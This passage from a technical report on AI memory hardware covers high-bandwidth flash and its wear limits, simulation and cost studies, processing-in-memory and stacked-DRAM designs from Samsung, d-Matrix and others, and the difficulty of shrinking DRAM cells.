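Even the fastest flash takes one or two microseconds to start delivering a 4,096-byte page. HBF has the same delay but makes up for it by reading hundreds of pages at once. Alper Ilkbahar, the former head of Optane, said in an interview published by Sandisk that for running AI models "it's bandwidth that matters, not latency."

The designers divide each chip into many small arrays of cells, called planes, and each plane can read its own page. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, assume 25 planes per chip, 16 chips per stack and one microsecond per page. That gives

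25 × 16 × 4,096 bytes ÷ 1 microsecond ≈ 1,638 GB a second

which is the bandwidth of an HBM4 stack. Every plane also has two small buffers. While one page travels out of the first buffer, the plane reads the next page into the second, so the data keeps flowing.

More planes need more reading circuits. Sandisk makes these circuits on a separate wafer and bonds it to the wafer of cells, which leaves more room for the cells. Each cell holds one bit, compared with three or four in large drives, so that a single measurement is enough to read it. Through-silicon vias carry the data down to a base die, which corrects errors and sends the data to the processor.

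HBF reaches its full speed only if the processor uses everything it fetches. If a program needed just 64 bytes from each page, an HBF stack would deliver about 26 GB of useful data a second, half as much as one DDR5 module. Ma and Patterson compare the two kinds of stack as follows.

| | One HBF stack | One HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
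| Power | under 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Wait for a read | microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Tolerance of rewriting | low | high |

They expect the difference in capacity to grow, because flash still doubles in capacity every three years and DRAM is slowing down.

### Which data belongs in flash

Ma and Patterson conclude that a processor with HBF will still need ordinary DRAM. Flash suits model weights because the operator writes them once, when installing the model, and then only reads them. It also suits reference material that changes slowly, such as the web pages behind a search service or the code a programming assistant works on. It is a poor fit for a KV cache, because the system writes a new one for every conversation.

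The wear is easy to estimate. Son and colleagues put the endurance of flash with one bit per cell at 100,000 cycles of writing and erasing. Makers have not published a figure for HBF. If the controller spreads the writing evenly, a stack can absorb

512 GB × 100,000 = 51.2 million GB

before it wears out. Over three years, a common warranty period for AI processors, that allows 0.54 GB of writing a second per stack, or 4.3 GB for eight stacks. The cache for a 32K-token text takes 10.7 GB in the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, so the eight stacks could accept one new text of that length every 2.5 seconds. A processor that produced 1,000 tokens a second, in answers of 500 tokens each, would take on two new texts a second and wear out its flash in about seven months. Reusing the cache when several users send the same text would make the flash last longer.

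Reading a model's weights also wears out flash, though indirectly. Each time a chip reads a page, it puts a voltage on the other pages in the same block, which slowly disturbs their charge. The controller therefore has to rewrite the block's data after about a million reads at most. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from Huawei, assumes blocks of 1,024 pages. If a model reads every page of a block for every token, it reaches a million reads after about 980 tokens, or 20 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Each rewrite uses up one of the block's 100,000 cycles, so the block would last about 23 days.

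Their simulations agree with this rough calculation. The blocks holding the most heavily used weights of five models wore out in 7 to 33 days of continuous work. Those of Llama 3.1 405B lasted a year, but only because that model reads all its weights for every token and so produced about three tokens a second. An average life of eight years would require an endurance of ten million cycles, a hundred times the usual figure. Moving busy weights into rarely used blocks could spread the wear further. Until makers publish an endurance figure, though, this is probably the most serious doubt about HBF.

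### What the simulations found

Son and colleagues tested the boldest use of HBF, replacing HBM almost entirely. They simulated processors with eight HBM4 stacks, with seven HBF stacks and one HBM stack, and with eight HBF stacks. The processors ran two large Meta models, Llama 3 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, on texts whose average length ranged from about 1,700 to 103,500 tokens. Each user had to receive a token at least every tenth of a second.

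Running either model took at least four processors with HBM4 alone, but only one with HBF. In most cases, that one processor served more users than each processor did in a group of eight with HBM4. In groups of eight, those with only HBF served 1.7 to 5.3 times as many users at once as those with HBM4. The gain in total speed was smaller and shrank as groups grew. With 16 processors and long texts, HBF produced only 4% more tokens than HBM4 on Llama 4 under a strict time limit, and 15% more when answers could take up to a day.

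These gains required the full 1,638 GB a second. Son and colleagues also simulated stacks of existing fast flash, at about 350 GB a second each. Those systems often served fewer users than HBM4 did and left up to 95% of their capacity empty. A group of 16 chips of Kioxia's XL-Flash, one of the fastest types on sale, delivers 262 GB a second, so Sandisk needs about six times that bandwidth. Keeping the KV cache in flash also required far more than 100,000 cycles over three years in most of the cases Son and colleagues tested.

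FLINT keeps the KV cache in HBM and puts only the weights in HBF. Oliveira and colleagues simulated one processor with 192 GB of HBM and 4 TB of HBF, running six models, five of which were mixture-of-experts models. Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token, so nobody knows far in advance which weights the processor will need. An earlier design called H3, which NAND Research's *HBF Announcement* attributes to SK hynix, fetches weights on a schedule fixed before the model runs. In the FLINT simulations, 80% to 95% of the data H3 fetched for the mixture-of-experts models had been fetched before and discarded too early.

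FLINT's controller waits for the processor's actual requests, groups those that fall on the same page, and holds the data in the planes' buffers until the processor has finished with it. Making a fresh copy of a block takes 54 milliseconds (3 to erase a block and 51 to write its 1,024 pages), and the plane cannot serve other reads during that time. Copying in place made the models run about 20 times slower. FLINT removes this delay by adding a spare plane to each chip to receive the copies, which enlarges the chip by 3.1%.

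Each FLINT processor produced 2.2 times as many tokens as a processor in an HBM-only group, and 6.2 times as many as H3. A single FLINT processor could serve one user of any of the five mixture-of-experts models within 50 milliseconds per token, while HBM-only systems needed four to eight processors just to hold the weights. But serving one user at a time is the worst case for a group of processors, which then spend 74% to 85% of their time waiting for each other. FLINT's advantage narrowed with 64 users, and on Llama 3.1 405B both systems needed 128 processors and FLINT used 64% more energy per token.

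An, Li and Du (2026), in *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?*, asked whether the saved processors would pay for the flash. They compared systems with and without HBF across nine models, five kinds of work and two processors, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card and its H200 for data centres. HBF reduced the number of processors needed in 98 of 468 comparisons. The highest price worth paying for a stack, measured in processors, is

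(processors needed without HBF − processors needed with it) ÷ number of stacks

Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, needed 16 H200s without HBF, or two H200s with a total of eight HBF stacks. The eight stacks replaced 14 processors, so HBF saved money as long as a stack cost less than 14 ÷ 8 = 1.75 times as much as a processor. HBF saved money in 63 of the 98 cases if a stack cost half as much as a processor, and in 42 if it cost the same.

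The savings came mostly from short chats and from conversations in which the user pauses and returns. HBF saved no processors in any of the 108 comparisons with AI agents that use tools. This fits poorly with SK hynix's case for HBF, which is based on the growing amount of data that agents produce, according to *SK Hynix bets on high-bandwidth flash to tackle AI memory bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026). However, the two claims are not quite about the same thing, since An and colleagues used HBF mainly for weights and kept active caches in faster memory. The savings also depended on the assumptions. An and colleagues rechecked 14 cases in which HBF had saved processors, using nine different sets of assumptions, and it saved processors under all nine in only two cases.

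### Cheap capacity, expensive bandwidth

HBF costs about a tenth as much per gigabyte to make as HBM4, according to *HBF could cut AI memory costs but squeeze NAND supply* (Wang, 2026). An HBF stack holds about eleven times as much as an HBM4 stack, so the two should cost roughly the same. Sandisk promises a similar cost.

The graphics-chip company OXMIQ Labs was less optimistic at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, although its founder, Raja Koduri, has been on Sandisk's advisory board for HBF since 2025. OXMIQ modelled a rack of 72 processors running Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Tom's Hardware reports that, for the same cost and power, using HBF increased the rack's memory from 20.7 TB to 294.9 TB but reduced its bandwidth from 1,584 TB a second to 922.

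With HBF, each processor could hold its own copy of the model, so the rack ran 72 copies with 12.8 TB a second of bandwidth each. With HBM, each copy needed eight processors, so the rack ran nine copies with 176 TB a second each and could answer a single user up to 14 times faster. HBF was cheaper when each copy served few users, though ServeTheHome reports that 85% of HBF's capacity then went unused. HBM becomes cheaper as the number of users grows, because they need more bandwidth.

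Estimates of HBF's power use vary even more than estimates of its cost. Sandisk says a stack uses nearly the same power as HBM4. An and colleagues assume 8 picojoules per bit read, or about 105 watts at full speed, while Oliveira and colleagues assume 20 picojoules, or about 260 watts. To keep each stack within 20 watts, An and colleagues limited it to 281 GB a second, about a sixth of its advertised speed. Their results therefore apply to much slower flash than Sandisk promises, and HBF would further reduce the number of processors needed if it could run faster without overheating.

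### From a proposal to a first chip

Sandisk presented HBF at its investor day in February 2025, promising 8 to 16 times the capacity of HBM at the same cost. That August it began working with SK hynix on a common standard and said it would deliver the first samples in the second half of 2026. In February 2026 the two companies moved the work to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware.

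SK hynix and Sandisk published the first specification for high-bandwidth flash on 3 August 2026. *SK hynix, Sandisk unveil standards for high-bandwidth flash memory* (Nam, 2026) reports that the specification allows stacks of 8 or 16 chips holding up to 512 GB, with bandwidth from about 0.4 to 3.0 TB a second. The slowest of its three grades, at 384 GB a second, is close in speed to the stacks of existing flash that did badly in Son and colleagues' simulations. High-bandwidth flash stacks connect to the processor through UCIe, an open standard for linking chips in one package, so any processor maker can use them.

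Ten days later Sandisk announced that it had finished designing the first chip and sent it for manufacture. According to StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die*, the chips still have to meet their targets, enough of them have to work, and they have to survive stacking. The later steps are heat and endurance tests, software for the processors, and the customers' own tests. Sandisk now expects samples in 2027, and TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026) cites notes from two banks that put mass production in 2028.

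No company is publicly known to have ordered HBF. Google and the chip start-up Tenstorrent contributed to the specification, and ServerNews' *Sandisk спроектировала первый кристалл HBF и готовит выпуск образцов в 2027 году* (2026) also lists Meta as a member of the consortium. Members have a say in the design but are not obliged to buy anything. ServerNews does not list Nvidia or AMD as members, and both would have to build HBF into their processors for it to sell widely. Ma and Patterson's support for HBF deserves slightly less weight because both work at Google, and Patterson joined the consortium's advisory group after they published their paper.

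Kioxia, Sandisk's manufacturing partner, has not joined the consortium. According to ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде* (2026), it plans to attach fast flash to processors through CXL as an alternative to DRAM. In August 2025 Kioxia showed a prototype module for small servers that linked flash chips in a chain instead of a stack. The module held 5 TB and delivered 64 GB a second, so reading all its data once would take 78 seconds, compared with about a third of a second for an HBF stack.

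### Drives and disks for AI data

AI has also changed the design of ordinary storage. Some new drives are very large, such as a 256 TB flash drive for AI that Sandisk said would ship in 2026. Reading the whole drive would take about five hours at 14 GB a second, the speed that Oliveira and colleagues assume for a fast drive, so it suits large collections of data that a system reads only in part. StorageNewsletter reports that Sandisk's next generation of flash for such drives should fit 60% more bits into the same area than an earlier generation. Sandisk is also combining an existing cell array with newer circuits, which raises performance without the cost of re-equipping a factory for a new array.

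Other drives handle many small reads. Searching a large index, for example, means fetching small items from all over a drive, so the number of reads per second matters more than bandwidth. Kioxia's GP1 drive can make 10 million reads a second, according to *Kioxia GP1 Wins FMS Best of Show With 10 Million IOPS* (2026), which is only 5 GB a second if each read is 512 bytes. Kioxia is also developing a drive for Nvidia that makes 100 million reads a second, according to Blocks and Files. Nvidia has therefore given more visible support to Kioxia's approach than to HBF.

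Flash drives can also store KV caches between a user's messages, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again. Writing these caches wears out a drive, as it would HBF, but an operator can replace a worn drive cheaply. Replacing worn HBF could mean also replacing the processor in the same package.

Hard disks, which are slower and cheaper than flash, hold the data that AI systems use least. WD, the disk maker that used to own Sandisk, is developing disks that use much less power and hold more data but handle slightly fewer small reads. It intends them for data that is needed too often to keep on tape but too seldom to justify an ordinary disk, and it expects customers to begin testing them in 2027. Any company with large archives could use these disks, and many kinds of business could use the very large flash drives, so both should keep selling if AI spending falls. The market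 for storing KV caches would shrink along with the AI services.

### Does HBF escape the volume trap?

HBF uses 3D flash cells, so sales of ordinary flash already cover most of the cost of its process, whereas 3D XPoint needed a new process whose cost had to be recovered from very few sales. Sandisk also makes its ordinary flash with the wafer bonding that HBF needs, and SK hynix has years of experience with stacking.

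HBF still has its own costs for a special chip, a base die and stacking. If these came to $300 million a year, they would add $300 to each stack at a volume of a million stacks, or $3,000 at 100,000. At the $4 a gigabit that HBM4 was approaching in October 2026, a 48 GB stack costs about $1,500, so HBF could absorb an extra $300 per stack but not $3,000. A million stacks would equip 125,000 processors with eight stacks each. One large cloud company could order that many, whereas XPoint needed thousands of customers to change their servers.

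Sandisk's more immediate problem is where to make the chips. Its only wafer factories are shared with Kioxia and, according to ServerNews, are unlikely to make HBF wafers just for Sandisk. In April 2026, Sandisk was reportedly preparing a pilot line, probably in Japan, to start near the end of the year. SK hynix makes its own flash and could produce HBF without Kioxia, but it has given no date.

The shortage also makes HBF less attractive to produce. An HBF chip holds 256 gigabits, while Sandisk's densest ordinary chip in early 2025 held 2,048. If the two chips are about the same size, a wafer of HBF holds an eighth as much data. At a tenth of HBM4's price, HBF would sell for about $3.20 a gigabyte, so a wafer of ordinary flash would bring in as much revenue at 40 cents a gigabyte, without any stacking. Wang warns that HBF could also leave less flash for makers of ordinary drives.

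HBF will probably reach mass production around 2028, when the new memory factories open. It could withstand a fall in memory prices better than XPoint did, because even if the price of HBM fell by 60%, HBF at its present cost would still be a quarter as expensive per gigabyte as HBM. But operators who could afford plenty of HBM would have less reason to accept HBF's slower reads and risk of wear.

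HBF has few obvious buyers outside AI. Its chips might work well in drives built for many small reads, which need fast flash with many planes, and its makers could switch wafer production back to ordinary flash fairly easily. Techniques for adding planes and bonding wafers would be useful in later flash chips even if no one bought the HBF stacks.

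## Putting computation inside or next to memory

High-bandwidth flash would put far more data beside the processor, but the processor would still have to fetch every byte before using it. An older idea is to do some of the calculating where the data is stored. Memory companies tried this for years but sold few such products. AI demand has revived the idea, because a processor running a language model spends most of its time fetching data for very simple arithmetic.

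### The energy cost of moving data

Sending a bit along a wire means charging the wire, so a longer wire takes more energy. Ma and Patterson give typical power and bandwidth figures that show how much. An HBM4 stack uses 40 watts to deliver 1,638 GB a second, which comes to

40 ÷ (1,638 × 10⁹ × 8) ≈ 3 picojoules per bit

The first three rows below come from the same calculation for other memories. The last two rows are values that Jia, Ling and colleagues used to simulate a stacked chip in *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026).

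| Step | Energy for 8 bits |
|---|---|
| Fetch from a DDR5 module | 235 picojoules |
| Fetch from a low-power (LPDDR5) module | 59 picojoules |
| Fetch from an HBM4 stack | 24 picojoules |
| Cross a direct copper bond between two chips | 7 picojoules |
| Multiply two numbers and add the result to a total | at most 0.04 picojoules |

The figure for the copper bond leaves out the energy needed to read the DRAM cells, so a complete fetch would use more, but the differences are still large. The 40 GB model described earlier needs about 1 joule per token to fetch its weights from HBM4, or 400 watts at 410 tokens a second. The 70 billion multiplications for each token use less than 0.003 joules.

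### Why the first products sold little

Ma and Patterson distinguish two approaches that researchers often confuse. Processing-in-memory (PIM) puts the computing circuits on the memory chip, while processing-near-memory (PNM) puts them on a separate chip nearby. Ma and Patterson estimate that PIM offers 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, and PNM 2 to 5 times.

Processing-in-memory (PIM) is fast because a DRAM chip can read much more data internally than it can send out. The chip divides its cells into banks, which can all read at once, but its pins can carry only a fraction of that data. A small processor beside each bank can use the data without sending it through the pins.

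In 2021, Samsung showed HBM-PIM, a version of HBM with processors built into the memory, and piloted it in AMD's AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware. SK hynix added computing circuits to GDDR, the memory used in graphics cards. The French start-up UPMEM sold memory modules with built-in processors that fit a server's ordinary memory slots.

The logic circuits in all three products were slow and power-hungry because DRAM factories make transistors that leak very little charge, which suits memory cells but not logic. Jia and colleagues add that the DRAM process has too few layers of wiring for dense SRAM, so the small processors have nowhere to keep data they will soon need again.

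The circuits also take up space on the memory chip. Samsung had to remove some of HBM-PIM's banks to fit them in, so each chip held less. A specialized chip with less capacity, lower sales and few suppliers cannot match the price of standard memory.

In Ma and Patterson's experience at Google, software was the worst obstacle. Each processor can access only its own bank, so programmers have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to exchange data. The 40 GB model would need at least 625 pieces, and a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need more than 15,000. After each layer, the system has to collect the partial results from all the pieces, add them up and send the sums back out. With PNM, the pieces can be 16 to 32 GB, so two or three would be enough for the 40 GB model.

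By 2026 Samsung had moved the technique from HBM to phone memory. SK hynix was focusing instead on cooling and taller HBM stacks, the subjects of its work at the Hot Chips conference that August (권, 2026, *삼성전자 '생각하는 메모리' vs SK하이닉스 '식히는 HBM'*). Neither SK hynix's GDDR chips nor UPMEM's modules have become a regular part of AI data centres.

### Samsung's second attempt

In August 2026 Samsung introduced LPDDR5X-PIM, which adds computing circuits to the type of low-power memory used in phones and some laptops. Every memory bank has its own circuits, and Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung no longer has to remove banks to fit them.

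The chip has two modes. In one, it behaves like any other LPDDR5X chip. In the other, the processor sends 512 bytes of input numbers, which the memory splits into 16 packets, one for each bank. Each bank multiplies its packet by the weights it already holds and adds up the products, and the processor reads only the totals.

An ordinary memory controller reorders requests to save time, which would cause errors in a calculation that depends on their order. Samsung avoids this by tying each step of the calculation to the memory address in the request, so the steps can arrive in any order.

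Samsung tested the chip with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 메모리 안에서 AI 연산…LPDDR5X-PIM 성능 공개*, reports that the model produced 81.3 tokens a second, up from 27 with standard LPDDR5X, but the whole job took 5.4 seconds instead of 12.3, a smaller gain. If only generating the answer got faster, that phase took about 10.3 of the original 12.3 seconds, and the other 2 did not change. The model generated tokens only three times as fast although the chip has eight times the bandwidth, probably in part because inputs and totals still have to travel through the pins.

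Phones avoid most of the problems that PIM had in data centres. A phone runs small models for one user with fairly short texts, so the software has less data to divide up. Ma and Patterson, who reject PIM for data centres, consider it plausible for phones. The new chip uses the same package as standard LPDDR5X and works with existing memory controllers. 凤凰网 reports that the South Korean chip company DeepX plans to use it with its DX-M2 processor.

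LPDDR5X-PIM depends less on AI data centres than any other design in this section because its customers are phone and computer makers. But those companies have been putting less memory in their products because of the shortage, so few may pay extra for LPDDR5X-PIM while prices remain high.

### Stacking DRAM on the processor

The base die of an HBM stack is a natural place for processing circuits because all the stack's data already passes through it. Ma and Patterson estimate that processing the data there would use a third to half as much power as sending it to the processor, at the same bandwidth. Getting more bandwidth requires a new connection between memory and processor.

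Samsung presented a three-phase plan at Hot Chips for integrating memory and processor more closely, according to Tom's Hardware. In the first phase, the memory stack's base die, which Samsung now makes with a 4-nanometre logic process, takes over some of the processor's functions. This frees space on the processor, which is already close to the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print. Samsung then plans to move more of the processor's work, including some calculation, into the memory stack. The last phase, called zHBM, puts the processor directly under the DRAM and removes the interposer between them.

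HBM stacks can sit only along the processor's edges, but DRAM on top of the processor can connect across its whole surface. Micron is also developing memory that sits directly on processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*.

Heat is the main difficulty. DRAM loses its charge faster when it is hot and needs more frequent refreshing, so designers try to keep it below 85°C. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStack*, a study of stacked AI processors, estimate the temperature rise for a stack of about one square centimetre as

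(0.56 + 0.01 × number of DRAM layers) × power in watts

At 100 watts, a stack with four layers becomes 60 degrees hotter than its surroundings, and one with nine layers becomes 65 degrees hotter. Adding layers heats the DRAM much less than putting it on a hot processor does.

Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a lower speed and voltage, which slows decode only slightly because decode needs few calculations for each byte. Better cooling would also help. SK hynix has designed an HBM package with an insert that carries heat from the hottest spot up to the cooling plate, and says this lowers resistance to heat flow by more than 30%.

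### Raptor and PieceMakers

The American start-up d-Matrix plans to release Raptor, a processor with stacked DRAM, in 2027. The company's current product, Corsair, computes inside SRAM. *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026) reports that d-Matrix tested the stacking on a chip named Pavehawk. Raptor's DRAM is under the processor, the reverse of Samsung's zHBM, so that the processor, which runs hotter, can sit next to the cooling plate.

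Each d-Matrix Raptor card holds only 32 GB, in up to four DRAM layers, according to 商傳媒's *美新創d-Matrix推AI推論晶片 Raptor 頻寬密度宣稱超越輝達Rubin 20倍* (2026). *Даже новейшая HBM4 кажется крайне медленной на этом фоне* (MPAK, 2026) gives its bandwidth as 100 TB a second. A card would have about six times the bandwidth of a processor with eight standard HBM4 stacks, but a twelfth of the capacity.

Knight reports that Satyam Srivastava of d-Matrix said in an interview that the company's stacked DRAM has ten times the bandwidth of HBM. Comparisons with current products support a smaller advantage. Raptor would have only about four times the bandwidth of eight of Samsung's faster HBM4 stacks. The company may have been comparing its memory with older HBM.

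The 40 GB model would need two Raptor cards, which could produce up to

200,000 ÷ 40 = 5,000 tokens a second

for one user, ignoring the cost of communication between the cards. They would have 24 GB left for KV caches, enough for two users with 32K tokens each. Serving many people with long texts would therefore take many more cards.

d-Matrix plans racks of up to 72 cards. Such a rack would hold 2.3 TB and read 7,200 TB a second. The HBM rack that OXMIQ modelled, also with 72 processors, holds nine times as much data but reads it at less than a quarter of the speed.

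d-Matrix says Raptor can give a single user 2,121 tokens a second on GLM-5.2 and 785 on Kimi K3, two large Chinese models. It presumably calculated these speeds, since it has not released the chip.

The company expects customers to use its processors alongside Nvidia's. It has adopted Nvidia's technology for connecting other companies' chips to Nvidia systems, and it claims that a Corsair server can raise the utilization of older Nvidia processors from about 20% to as much as 80%. The company therefore has less need to persuade customers to replace all their existing hardware, but Raptor's sales would suffer if AI companies stopped expanding.

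PieceMakers, a Taiwanese DRAM designer, is aiming at smaller devices. It partners with Nanya, one of the smaller DRAM makers that have profited from the shortage. *Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that PieceMakers bonds custom DRAM directly to a customer's processor and will ship its first stacked products in 2027. Until then, its income comes mainly from design fees.

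PieceMakers began trading on Taiwan's Emerging Stock Board on 16 September 2026 (Han, 2026, *Backed by Nanya partnership, PieceMakers eyes AI memory upgrade boom*). *Buding Tech* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), whose title is a version of the company's Chinese name, puts its revenue for the first half of 2026 at NT$1.09 billion (roughly $35 million), compared with NT$823 million in all of 2025. More than half of the first-half revenue was profit. Customers who pay for design work carry part of the risk that a product will not sell, which is help that Intel and Micron did not have with 3D XPoint.

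### What the simulations found

Most of the evidence for stacked DRAM comes from simulations. Mo and colleagues compared modelled 3D processors with Nvidia's H200, which uses HBM. When they checked their software against real Nvidia servers, its speed predictions were off by about 13% on average. They also checked it against an emulation of a 3D chip of their own design.

Every system in the comparison had the same total area of processor silicon, and the H200's design was scaled to the same manufacturing process. For each 800 square millimetres of silicon, the 3D systems had four layers of DRAM with 64 GB of capacity and 13.1 TB a second of bandwidth, while the H200 had 141 GB and 4.8 TB a second.

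In decode, the 3D systems produced up to 2.79 times as many tokens when serving one user at a time, roughly in line with their extra bandwidth. With 1,024 users in a batch, they produced 1.3 to 1.48 times as many. In prefill, where bandwidth matters little, the two designs were about equally fast.

Adding more DRAM layers helped only up to a point. Data takes time to arrive, so a processor has to reserve room for everything that is on its way:

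usable bandwidth ≤ buffer size ÷ waiting time

More bandwidth requires bigger buffers. At 13.1 TB a second and a wait of 100 nanoseconds, for example, the buffers must hold 1.3 MB. The buffers and the connections to the DRAM take space from the calculating circuits. In the simulations, usable bandwidth peaked at about nine layers and was 39.6% lower with twelve. The best number of layers for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, also depended on the workload.

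| Work | Users in a batch | Best number of DRAM layers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode | 4 | about 9 |
| Decode | 1,024 | 6–7 |
| Prefill | few | about 7 |
| Prefill | many | 2 |

Many of the designs went above 85°C, especially in decode with large batches, but Mo and colleagues found fast designs that stayed below that temperature for every kind of work. They did not include manufacturing costs or the share of stacks that fail. Both are likely to be higher for 3D designs, since one bad bond can ruin a processor as well as its memory.

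Jia and colleagues simulated a smaller device for models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their design has DRAM on top, an advanced chip at the bottom that does only arithmetic, and a cheaper chip in the middle that handles connections, scheduling and the less regular calculations. They call the design PIM, but by Ma and Patterson's definition it is PNM, because the arithmetic and the memory are on separate chips.

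The simulated device ran attention, the step in which the model compares a token with earlier ones, 4.95 times as fast on average as a small graphics processor. That processor had 30.7 GB a second of memory bandwidth, less than one DDR5 module provides. The device was 1.68 times as fast as H²-LLM, an earlier stacked design.

In the simulation, the stack stayed below 64°C, but it used only 12 watts and had liquid cooling, which few small devices have. Jia and colleagues also calculated that the third chip saves money only if each bonding step costs less than about $5.

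### Keeping the whole model in SRAM

Cerebras and Groq took the opposite approach and kept models in SRAM, which sits among the calculating circuits and delivers data almost at once but holds little. Groq's first chip held 230 MB, so the 40 GB model would need at least 174 of them. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, and its WSE-3, released in 2024, has 44 GB of SRAM. Loading the 40 GB model would leave 4 GB, enough for about 12,000 tokens of KV cache across all users.

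Groq's chips and Cerebras's wafers were already full, so adding SRAM would have left less room for calculation. As models and KV caches grew, both companies had to add external DRAM.

Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on the wafer in its CS-6 system, two generations away, according to Tom's Hardware. The company says this will reduce the silicon area each system needs. Its wafers already run a very fast version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so some customers are willing to pay for speed.

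In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology on a non-exclusive basis and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. The companies did not publish a price. Tom's Hardware reported that by August 2026 Nvidia had a rack of Groq-based chips in production. The deal suggests that Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, did not expect HBM alone to be fast enough for every service. It is weaker evidence that SRAM can replace HBM, because Nvidia still relies on HBM for its main processors.

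### Can these designs outlast today's models?

AI developers release new models every few months, but a chip takes years to design and manufacture. The more closely a chip fits one kind of model, the more likely it is to be out of date when it arrives.

Jia and colleagues' device ran attention 14.2 times as fast as the graphics processor on OPT-6.7B, an older model that keeps separate keys and values for every attention head. The speedup fell to 7.0 times on Llama 3 8B, which shares keys and values among groups of four heads, and to 3.6 times on PaLM-8B, which shares one set among all its heads. They reached 3.6 times only after quadrupling the number of arithmetic circuits. With the original number, the device was slower than AttAcc, an earlier PIM design. Since most open models now share keys and values, a chip designed around older models could lose much of its advantage.

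Ma and Patterson note that diffusion models produce all the tokens of an answer together and refine them in several passes, which mainly requires more computation. If such models replaced today's text-generating models, fast stacked memory would be less valuable.

Some investors accept the risk of specialized chips. SK hynix has invested in Etched, a start-up valued at about $10 billion, whose chips run only transformers, the family to which nearly all current language models belong (Udinmwen, 2026, *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*). Designing a chip for transformers in general is safer than designing it for one type of attention, since transformers have remained dominant while their attention methods changed.

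LPDDR5X-PIM is the safest of the designs because it still works as ordinary memory if nobody uses its computing circuits, and because those circuits multiply and add, which almost every neural network needs. Raptor and zHBM are more specialised, but their bandwidth could also help scientific programs, which often have to wait for memory.

A common standard would help the stacked designs most. Their DRAM has to match the layout of a particular processor, so a maker cannot easily sell leftover wafers to another customer. Ma and Patterson think the industry may need a standard for connecting the DRAM to the processor. HBM had a JEDEC standard, unlike the rival Hybrid Memory Cube, and this probably helped HBM survive its years of poor sales.

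The best number of layers in the simulations ranged from two to about nine, so one standard stack would not suit every use. A standard could specify the contacts on each layer and leave the number of layers open. For phones, Samsung has begun work on a standard for the next generation, LPDDR6-PIM, and hoped for a first specification from JEDEC in 2026. A standard would let other makers sell compatible chips, which should lower the price and remove one of the reasons customers avoided the first PIM products.

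## New DRAM cells and the companies trying to replace today's designs

HBM, zHBM and Raptor all use DRAM cells much like those in a laptop but move data out of them faster. The cell has shrunk slowly for a decade. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron plan to redesign it, while Intel and several start-ups are working on other cells or other ways of stacking chips. Most of the newcomers' designs are due around 2030, about two years after the factories that could end the shortage.

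### Why the capacitor is hard to shrink

DRAM density doubled every 18 months at its fastest, so a fourfold gain took three years. At the rate Patel and colleagues measured for the decade to 2024, the same gain would take 20 years.

The capacitor is a large part of the problem. It has a capacitance of about 6.5 femtofarads, and the 40,000 electrons of a full charge bring it to about one volt. To read a cell, the chip sets the bitline to half a volt and then connects it to the capacitor. The bitline also serves many other cells and has a capacitance of over 30 femtofarads, so the cell's charge changes its voltage only slightly:

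0.5 volts × C ÷ (C + B)

Here C is the cell's capacitance and B is the bitline's. With C at 6.5 and B at 30, the change is 0.089 volts. Halving C would reduce it to 0.049 volts. Makers also have to shrink the sense amplifiers to fit the narrower bitline spacing, which makes the amplifiers less sensitive as the signal gets weaker.

The capacitor is a deep, narrow hole lined with thin films, and its capacitance depends on the area of the walls. If a maker cuts the width by 30%, the hole has to be 43% deeper to keep the same area, which doubles the ratio of depth to width. The holes are already nearly a hundred times as deep as they are wide. Etching them deeper requires a thicker protective mask, which is harder to pattern, and the factory then has to coat the whole depth with defect-free films a few nanometres thick.

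Patel and colleagues found that Samsung and SK hynix gained little density when they began printing DRAM with extreme ultraviolet light, the finest method available. Samsung's 1c process did better, fitting 70% more bits on a wafer than 1a, two generations earlier. At one doubling per decade, that gain would take nearly eight years. Two generations usually take about half as long, so progress has probably recovered somewhat.

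### A smaller cell, then layers of cells

Since 2007 a DRAM cell has covered 6F² of silicon, where F is half the spacing of the printed lines. The next step for DRAM makers is a 4F² cell, which is a third smaller at the same line spacing. A flat transistor doesn't fit in that area, so it has to stand upright, with the bitline below it, the gate wrapped around its middle and the capacitor on top. In Samsung's version, the factory builds the transistors and bitlines, turns the wafer over and bonds it to a second wafer for support. It then thins the exposed side down to the other ends of the transistors and builds the capacitors there.

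The chip as a whole shrinks less than the cell. If cells cover 60% of the chip and nothing else changes, the new chip has

0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.8

of the old area, so a wafer yields 25% more bits. That is slightly less than Samsung gained from each of its last two ordinary generations, which averaged about 30%. Upright transistors are also harder to make. A company that can still shrink the old cell therefore has little reason to hurry. The Chinese maker CXMT showed a 4F² chip in late 2023, and Patel and colleagues think it did so early because it was struggling to print finer lines.

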